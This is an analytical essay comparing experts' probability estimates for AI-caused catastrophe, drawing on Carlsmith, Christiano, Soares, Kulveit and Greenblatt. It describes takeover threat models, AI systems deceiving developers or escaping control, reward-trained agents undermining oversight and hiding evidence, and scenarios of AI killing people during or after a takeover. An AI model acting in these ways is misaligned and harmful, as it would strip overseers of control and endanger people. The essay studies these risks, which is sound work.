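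The people with the highest estimates gave every premise a high probability. Doubting one or two premises is enough to produce a low estimate, and the sceptics doubted different ones. The philosopher David Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2%, for example. Wallace thought powerful AI was unlikely by 2070 but expected it to do enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thought powerful AI would almost certainly be feasible, but that people would probably respond to early failures before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

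Moderate differences on each premise can also multiply into a large one. Daniel Kokotajlo's answer is never more than five times Ben Garfinkel's on any premise, but the product of Kokotajlo's answers is 44% and the product of Garfinkel's is 0.4%, a hundredfold gap. They disagree most about how hard it is to build safe systems (75% against 15%) and whether the damage would grow into disempowerment (95% against 30%). Thorstad's very low estimate also comes mostly from his answers on these two premises.

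The superforecasters' median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave disempowerment only a 5% chance once dangerous systems were in use, while he gave it 40%. They also doubted that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave a 50% chance that it would be one, thought the values of AI systems that escaped human control might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

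### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead ask what could save humanity. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough.

One is a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard. Even if superintelligence were impossible, millions of AI systems about as clever as people could threaten humanity if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. Progress would have to stop before AI reached that level, and before it produced anything terrorists could use to destroy the world.

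Humanity might instead ban the research, which the paper calls a cultural plateau. Decision-makers would have to believe that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and then cooperate even though each could gain by carrying on alone. An accident might persuade them if AI had clearly caused it and no simple repair would prevent another. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship development and the Three Mile Island accident greatly set back nuclear power in the United States, but no such accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

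If powerful systems arrive, humanity can survive through alignment, meaning that the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. The systems needn't care about people. For example, they might be absorbed in pure mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because AI needs energy and materials that people also need. And if an indifferent system left for space, its makers would try to build another that they could use.

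The remaining barrier is oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them. Oversight would have to work for the next few thousand years, the period the paper covers. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year (an invented figure), the chance of failure would be about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand.

This long horizon alone should make the paper's estimates higher than Carlsmith's. The paper's definition of doom also differs. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI governs while leaving people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world as disempowerment.

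For humanity to be destroyed, all four barriers must fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 66%. The paper gives these and three other examples:

| Chance that each barrier fails | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
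|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of failure at each barrier is nine times the strong optimist's, and the pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times as high. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%.

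Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us must also give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but a sceptic can accept it and still arrive at a lower risk. Giving alignment and oversight a 90% chance results in a 2% risk, and several of Carlsmith's reviewers were at least that confident. The calculation requires optimists to state their assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions are wrong.

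### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Carlsmith's appendix condenses his argument into three steps: powerful AI is feasible (65%), safe versions are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even that was too low, partly because of what he and others call the multi-stage fallacy.

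People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six, even if they know no more about AI in one case than in the other.

People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. Estimating the chance of disempowerment, for example, means assuming that companies have already released AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, despite any warnings. Institutions in that world are probably less competent than one would hope, so the next failure is more likely. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if a company released a dangerous system by accident.

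Soares recommended also listing what must go right. If survival requires three things and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the risk is 87.5%. Assigning the same cautious 50% to each of three requirements for disaster gives a risk of only 12.5%. Soares thought the list of requirements for survival described the situation better, but he wanted people to make both lists and reconcile them.

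Carlsmith found this helpful but didn't accept that survival required everything on Soares's list. He replied that people might survive even if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and that a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He also pointed out that some claims have several parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and be struck by lightning. A single direct estimate still depends on those parts, even if it doesn't list them. In his view, the case for doom has at least two parts, because powerful AI has to arrive and people have to die or lose control as a result. He doubted that most of the danger came from routes his premises left out.

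The reviews contain a little evidence of the bias. Kokotajlo, who shared Soares's worry, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises, but a group's overall median often differs from the product of its medians. Most other reviewers' overall estimates closely match the products of their answers, perhaps because they calculated them by multiplying.

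The bias is reason enough to distrust a low total that comes from many hesitant answers. But it can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who differed by a factor of 17 using the same three steps. Their views on timing also explain little of the gap. Assuming powerful AI is feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's three-step figures imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%.

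### The case for a very high estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the fullest case for a figure that high in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody knows in detail what those numbers do. This training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a system that pursues aims persistently succeeds more often. But its aims may not be the ones its developers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but humans invented contraception to avoid having children.

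Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that very few of the aims a system might acquire are best served by a world with people in it. A superintelligent system would use the Earth's resources for something else, and it would win any fight over them. We can't predict how it would win, just as a chess player can predict that a much stronger program will win but not which moves it will make. Developers can test their methods on weak systems, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to defeat everyone.

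In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares expected little help from early warnings. He argued that a system would do a trillion dollars of damage and then lose only if its abilities fell within a narrow range, great enough to cause a disaster but too limited to defeat humanity. He also expected the world to respond badly if it did get such a warning, noting that governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19.

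He also thought that intelligence alone would be enough to take over, because a system with an internet connection could earn money, hire people for physical work and design microscopic machines able to kill everyone at once. Carlsmith answered that a takeover is harder to explain without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking, because humans and other AI systems would have more time to resist a system that had to gain power through persuasion, trade or ordinary weapons. This disagreement strongly affects estimates for the premises about damage and disempowerment.

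The argument's strongest point is that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good aims. The step from there to 95% is weaker. One commenter on the exchange thought it plausible that training would produce dangerous aims, but saw no decisive argument that it almost always would, and didn't think anyone could be that confident about systems nobody yet knew how to build. The contraception example is also disputable, because AI developers can watch for unintended aims and change the training to correct them, and nothing did this during human evolution.

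### Does AI want anything?

A common reason for dismissing extinction risk from AI is that machines have no desires. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls that his main point in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was that AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and it wasn't clear that it did. He now places his old arguments among those that come to mind first and already have standard replies.

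The reply is that the danger doesn't require feelings. A chess program takes its opponent's queen whether or not it wants to win in any human sense. Carlsmith's premises require only that systems make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Soares argued that any system able to design a machine that works in the real world must plan in this way, because it has to concentrate on the few details that determine whether the machine will work.

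Boudry remains unconvinced, and in *What Does AI Want?* he answers "nothing much". This supports a low estimate only if it means that AI systems won't pursue an objective from one situation to the next when people get in the way, not just that they lack feelings. That could be true. Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that narrow systems, whose planning breaks down outside their own field, could do most of the useful work. Soares agreed that such systems would be an excellent way to avoid the danger if they could do something important enough to protect the world, but he didn't expect them to be able to.

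Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions the next step, from having objectives to seeking power. It raises five challenges to mathematical results that people cite in support of instrumental convergence, including a result that Soares helped to produce. Even a sound theorem of this kind would not be enough to show that AI will disempower humanity, because power can be useful to an agent that never seeks it, and seeking some power is very different from disempowering humanity. These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is nearly inevitable. They are much weaker support for Thorstad's 0.1% estimate on the difficulty of building safe systems, because a gap in the argument for danger isn't evidence of safety.

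Other reviewers offered more practical reasons for a low estimate. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable systems without first learning a lot about how their goals work, so developers would have the knowledge needed for safety by the time the systems were dangerous. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures with help from other AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power, unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems deceived their developers at once. His argument is perhaps the best of these because it holds even if some systems are misaligned.

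Gowers doesn't commit to a probability. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Recent progress bears most directly on the premise that powerful AI will be feasible by 2070, which Carlsmith gave a 65% probability in 2021. The safety leaders' median date for AGI is now 2033, and AI has advanced faster than the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected. Scientific research is one of the abilities Carlsmith listed. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research, partly because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed.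 The premise about incentives also looks more likely to hold, now that AI companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

If both premises were certain and all the other numbers stayed the same, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5% to 10%. Wallace's would rise from 2% to 21%, because his doubts were mainly about timing. Garfinkel's would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%, and the product of Kokotajlo's answers from 44% to 63%. The gap between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo would shrink from about a hundredfold to 37-fold, so most of their disagreement would remain even if both were certain that powerful AI is coming.

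The other numbers might change, however. Carlsmith put the probability that safe systems would be difficult to build at only 40%, partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress. That reason is much weaker if powerful AI arrives in ten years.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

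METR's review did not find that the models were dangerously misaligned, so it does not directly support Soares's 95% estimate. But it weakens the argument that the absence of a catastrophe so far proves alignment works. Of the four barriers in *AI Survival Stories*, the one in place in July 2026 most resembled a technical plateau, and it weakens with each more capable model.

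## Paul Christiano's separate numbers for takeover, mass death and a ruined future

Carlsmith's six premises end with AI systems disempowering nearly everyone, which leaves open how many people would die. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and a ruined future. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He published the numbers after quoting a few on a podcast and seeing people misinterpret them.

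| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other ruin |

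Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. "Powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. The estimates allow for whatever people will do to prevent disaster.

### Five exclusive outcomes

The three totals overlap. Subtracting the overlaps gives five exclusive outcomes:

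| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second row could still include billions of deaths, up to half of humanity. The last row also includes bad outcomes, such as a war that kills a third of humanity but from which the survivors recover, and any disaster that begins more than ten years after powerful AI is built.

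Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 depended on the definition of doom. It was 46% for any kind of ruined future, 31% for takeover or mass death, 22% for takeover, and 20% for mass death. He gave no separate figure for extinction, but it can't be above 20% within the ten years, because extinction would count as mass death. Some lists wrongly report the 46% as his extinction estimate. Even well-informed readers had been unsure of his view. One, whose own figure for a ruined future was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%.

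Splitting the 22% chance of takeover into two rows of 11% assumes that nearly every takeover happens within ten years of powerful AI. The 22% has no deadline, while the 11% for takeovers that kill most people covers only deaths within those ten years. Christiano said he thought nearly all takeovers would happen in that period, though his views weren't precise enough to distinguish takeover within ten years from takeover at any time. Even then, the second row would include takeovers that killed most people later. If the chance of those were 3%, for example, 14 of the 22 percentage points would eventually involve mass death, or 64% of takeovers instead of half.

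The 46% also rests on the assumption that humanity would never recover if more than half of all people died. Christiano called the 9% an "extinction probability" when adding up the total, but later admitted that this was imprecise.

His estimates were high compared with those of forecasters. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Christiano gave a 20% chance that more than half of humanity would die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, whenever that happens.

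But Christiano attributed a smaller share of the danger to mass death than some people with a lower p(doom) did. Mass death accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points in his p(doom), or 43%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%, so extinction makes up at least 75% of his p(doom). Buterin's p(doom) is about a quarter of Christiano's, but their probabilities of extinction could be similar.

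Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having 0.5 significant figures, since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Taken literally, half a significant figure distinguishes 10% from 30% but not 15% from 22%. The difference between 11% and 9% in the table therefore means nothing, and the table's numbers are best read as showing that he took each kind of disaster seriously. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was closely related to his work, and he advised against deferring even to that.

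### Why he gave takeover 22%

Christiano's estimate reflected his view that people knew little about how hard the problem was. In 2023 he wasn't sure whether AI systems would fake good behaviour, or whether systems trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He also didn't know how much research AI could do for people before it became able to take over. He had little sympathy for anyone who was confident either that the risk was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't.

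Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% in the world he expected. He therefore thought realistic efforts would prevent roughly 70% of those takeovers. He thought companies might solve the problem even without new laws, because they wanted a good product or because their employees and leaders were modestly concerned. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of takeover would eventually reach 80–90%.

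One critic put the equivalent probability above 95%. Christiano saw a real disagreement, but part of the gap came from their different assumptions. Christiano had assumed that nobody tried to avoid a takeover, while the critic assumed that people tried and their measures proved insufficient. The critic's assumption is closer to assuming the disaster itself, so it should produce a higher number.

The critic was also more pessimistic about the technology, believing that within a few years a small team might be able to build superintelligence in secret without massive resources. The critic thought that aligning it would be far harder than building it, and that many builders wouldn't realise this. Preventing disaster would then take drastic controls, which the critic did not expect governments to adopt. Christiano replied that someone confident that the problem was real and hard might reasonably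 double his takeover figures, which would raise 22% to 44%. The critic was reluctant to say how likely an adequate response was, and so gave no overall estimate to compare with Christiano's.

### His estimates in 2026

Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and has since given several estimates with much shorter horizons. In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November he gave the public Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him there as calling takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk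 than a 1% risk".

| Date | Outcome | Period | Assumption about prevention | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Takeover | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts | 22% |
| 2023 | Takeover by human-built AI | Until human mental work is obsolete | No effort | 50% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | Whatever people actually do | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | Whatever people actually do | 15% |
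| November 2026 | Takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |

The 15% from September is lower than the 22% from 2023, but the newer estimate covers only three years, so it doesn't show that he had become less worried. His total could have stayed the same, with more of the risk coming sooner, or it could have risen.

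The change between September and November is also less clear than it looks. The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) is more exact than what Christiano said. In ratio terms, a risk of 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano had probably become more worried, though. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

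In the interview he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He thought the risk of takeover would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. If only a superintelligent system could take over, these two figures imply that a superintelligence built within the year would have a chance of well over 30% of taking over that same year.

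His reasons had become more specific since 2023. He thought AI might soon do all AI research, with each improvement making it a better researcher. In his September statement, he wrote that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He had long considered this possible in theory, and he now thought recent incidents showed it was more than a theoretical risk.

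Slowing down might not solve the problem either. He told Patel that AI companies had such weak security that if one delayed a dangerous system, somebody could steal it or the methods behind it. He therefore wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them, though he admitted that few people shared this view.

None of these statements updates the split between takeovers that kill most people and takeovers that don't. In Toronto, Christiano said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived. The subtitle of Wells's article changed this to a claim that AI will probably kill most of us. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, led with another remark, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death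 for most people in the room. That could be true even if the chance of dying in an AI accident were well under 50%, because it would only have to be higher than the chance of dying from any other single cause, such as heart disease.

### Losing control gradually

Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require a sudden seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could permanently lose control without any AI system plotting against them. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function, and that AI could remove that need.

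Most people get the money they spend by working. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money stops going mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make employers even more dependent on AI.

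In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so rising wages wouldn't prove that the process had stopped.

Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideologies can spread, but one that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, a harmful one could outlast the people it harms. A small example of an idea spreading this way began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later AI models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

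Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even some autocrats a reason to educate them and extend their rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

People could try to use one of these systems to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion, and then become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't be enough.

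They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but have little say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in extinction, even if nobody intends it.

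Either version could fall into several of Christiano's categories. If AI systems that care little about people end up governing the world, that is a takeover. If people still nominally run governments and companies but can no longer change their direction, the outcome could count as some other kind of ruin. A famine that began twenty years after powerful AI was built would not count as mass death, because it falls outside his ten-year limit.

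The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger than the one for absolute disempowerment, which requires people who still have wealth, votes and legal rights to fail to protect their food supply over many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress while people still have enough power to change course.

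### Control by a small group

AI could also let a few people take control of everyone else. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forum writer nonplus (2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend, so it excludes takeover by misaligned AI.

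Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company total about 8%, because a government can usually see such a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The estimate is partly a gut feeling and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and its ranges are wide. It also can't be added to Christiano's takeover figure, because it assumes that people have solved the alignment problem. If there were a 60% chance (an invented figure) that this assumption held and superintelligence arrived this century, this route would contribute about 14%. That would be nearly all of Christiano's 15% for other kinds of ruin, which also covers humanity driving itself crazy or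 making unwise commitments it couldn't undo. But rule by a few people wouldn't always ruin the future, since they might govern well or later give up power.

### Deliberate and accidental killing

Christiano's categories separate deaths caused by a takeover from other deaths, but they don't show whether anyone meant to kill. Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-related extinction by intent and give one scenario for each of their five classes. The last column places each scenario in Christiano's scheme, assuming it happens within ten years of powerful AI.

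| Class | Scenario | Intended victims | Christiano's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve | None, apart from some protesters | Takeover with mass death |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger attack until a world war kills almost everyone | Enemy countries | Mass death without takeover |
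| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and vaccinates its own staff | People outside the company | Mass death without takeover |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until they have removed its flaws | Everyone | Mass death without takeover |
| AI | AI systems win a war with human allies, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the survivors as raw material | Opponents, then everyone | Takeover with mass death |

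Every class except the unintentional one involves deliberate killing, but only the terrorists start out intending to exterminate humanity. Critch and Tsimerman justify their broad definition of intentional killing with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who kills bystanders while trying to murder one person is still guilty of murdering the bystanders.

Even the unintentional scenario includes some deliberate killing, because machines kill people who violently protest their loss of power. It still counts as unintentional because most of the deaths come from hunger and other side effects of the machine economy.

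The taxonomy covers only killing, so it leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. These would probably take much longer than ten years, so they wouldn't count as mass death for Christiano either. The scenarios help answer people who can't imagine how AI could kill everyone, but they aren't evidence that it is likely. Each one depends on many steps going wrong in turn, such as governments handing control of drone fleets to machines and then failing to call them back.

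### Is the world too robust to ruin without a takeover?

One commenter on Christiano's estimates agreed with him about takeover but was much less worried about other routes to doom. The commenter thought the world was so robust that permanently derailing it would take active effort. They gave a 24% chance to takeover, 7% to other kinds of doom, 36% to a fine outcome and 33% to something that fit none of these categories.

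If the unclassified third is left out, the chance of a fine outcome becomes 54%, the same as Christiano's figure for none of his disasters. But the danger is distributed very differently:

| | Christiano | Commenter, without the unclassified third |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 22% | 36% |
| Ruin without takeover | 24% | 10% |
| Neither | 54% | 54% |

The totals match partly by luck, and the commenter suspected that their similarity mostly showed how uninformative these estimates are. The difference in the middle row still reflects a real disagreement about how well humanity would recover from disasters that don't put AI in charge.

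Christiano accepted part of the objection. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other lasting failures, because nothing outside the system would correct them. A pandemic makes the need for action obvious, whereas a permanent dictatorship can suppress the people who might correct it. He also expected powerful AI to speed up change so much that many crises could arrive within ten years. A new weapon might then cause a catastrophe before anyone developed a defence.

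The commenter's view has some historical support, since societies have recovered from wars, plagues and tyrannies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that abusive systems eventually collapsed because they still depended on people whose basic needs they failed to meet. If they are right, past recoveries are good evidence about the years before AI can replace human workers, but weaker evidence about the period Christiano's estimates cover, which is the ten years after human labour becomes obsolete.

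## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

Christiano's 2023 estimates imply that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people, but he gave no figure for extinction. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive today would die "in expectation", and humanity would have around a 25% chance of going extinct.

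"In expectation" means on average across all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does, the average death toll is the same as if exactly half of humanity were certain to die, and a randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of dying in either case.

Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort." The percentages are guesses, and some depend on very speculative ideas. But he gives a number for nearly every step, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

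### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover only if AI systems seize effectively all power, flagrantly violate their developers' intentions and answer to no other group of people. He would not count a case where the systems gained their power by trading with humans and mostly kept their side of the deals. His estimate therefore leaves out much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

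He uses "death" more broadly than most people do. It includes altering someone without their consent until they are effectively a different person. It also includes replacing a person with a digital copy of their brain, unless they agreed to this or would accept it after thinking it over.

Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. He doesn't count cases where people knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very different. Because the window is so long, his 25% can't be compared directly with estimates of extinction by 2100, or with Christiano's estimates of deaths within ten years of powerful AI. His definition also requires that no one survive, while the 2022 forecasting tournament would count it as extinction even if a thousand people were still living in a shelter.

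### Three causes of death

AI might kill people to gain or keep power, for example by releasing an engineered disease to get rid of anyone who could stop the takeover or reverse it later. Greenblatt also includes deaths from failed attempts along the way. If these killings wiped out humanity, it would be violent extinction, because the killing is deliberate even when it is only a means to something else.

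People might also die as a side effect of industrial expansion. AI systems in control of the planet could build so much industry that its heat boiled the oceans, or they could take living things apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt expects this to kill everyone if AI has full control and no reason to keep people alive. This would not be violent extinction, because the AI systems would not be trying to kill anyone. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario in which solar panels replace farmland is similar. Greenblatt also includes killing people who are slightly in the way in this category, which is a borderline case.

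The remaining cause is an AI system that actively aims to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. Training data contains a lot about humans, so a system could develop strange aims that are specifically about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because a system that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive today. Extinction for this reason would usually be violent, but not if the AI altered people's minds and left their bodies alive.

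### Why sparing people might cost so little

Almost everything that an expanding AI civilisation could use lies in other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, any delay puts some of those galaxies out of reach, but only a tiny share of them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In that time, AI would lose access to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is about $100,000.

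Most of the delay would come from moving people to safety. AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Keeping Earth habitable would take longer, though probably still less than a year, and AI would also give up about a billionth or less of the resources it could otherwise gain. Keeping people only as digital copies might mean sacrificing a trillionth.

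Greenblatt concludes that an AI system could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion if it gave human survival even very slight weight when choosing between plans. The survivors' lives might not be pleasant, since shelters would be enough to keep them alive while the oceans boiled.

Greenblatt sees two possible reasons for an AI to care whether humans survive. It might acquire a little kindness in training, even if its developers aligned it only as far as was good for business. Or someone else might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. This could be an alien civilisation that it meets later, or a partner in "acausal trade", a proposed form of cooperation between agents who can never communicate but can predict each other's choices. Greenblatt guessed that trade accounts for about 60% of his expectation that AI would care, and kindness for 40%.

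Slight concern for people would not always be enough to save them. An impatient system might value this year's growth so highly that even a month's delay to protect people seemed a large loss. Greenblatt notes that such a system would also be less likely to take over, because it would care less about rewards in the distant future and be more willing to make a deal with humans. If several AI systems were racing each other for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, any that stopped to protect people might lose a large share of those resources to its rivals.

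AI might also fail to act on such a small priority. People and organisations rarely do well at pursuing aims they barely care about, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks AI systems running a vast industrial project might be better at this.

An AI's slight concern for humans also does much less to prevent the other two causes of death. If killing a billion people raised the AI's chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, it would spare them only if it valued them at far more than a billionth of its future resources.

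### How the numbers fit together

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI has at least slight concern for human survival, and a 20% chance that something such as impatience or competition makes that concern ineffective. Together these give a 68% chance (85% × 80%) that people are safe from industrial expansion. He also gives a 30% chance that AI cares a good deal more, which would overcome many of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The chance of safety is then about 72% (85% × 85%), which he raises a little further because AI might not want to expand quickly at all.

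This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% is also the chance that AI has no concern for humans.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover | Violent? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Mostly not |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | Usually |
| Gaining or keeping power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Yes |
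| All causes | about 25% | |

The three figures add up to 24%. Strictly, the 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion doesn't wipe out humanity, so it adds about 4 points and the total is 23%. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%, which is reasonable for numbers this rough.

He then estimates that in the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average:

25% + 75% × 35% = about 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show how he arrived at 35%, but it fits his other numbers. Leaving out extinction, his figures imply that expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself about 21%. An active wish to kill might add 3%. If these three causes are independent, together they kill about 36%.

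In a later comment under Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%. It isn't clear whether the 25% covers expansion alone. If it does, adding the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to about a third.

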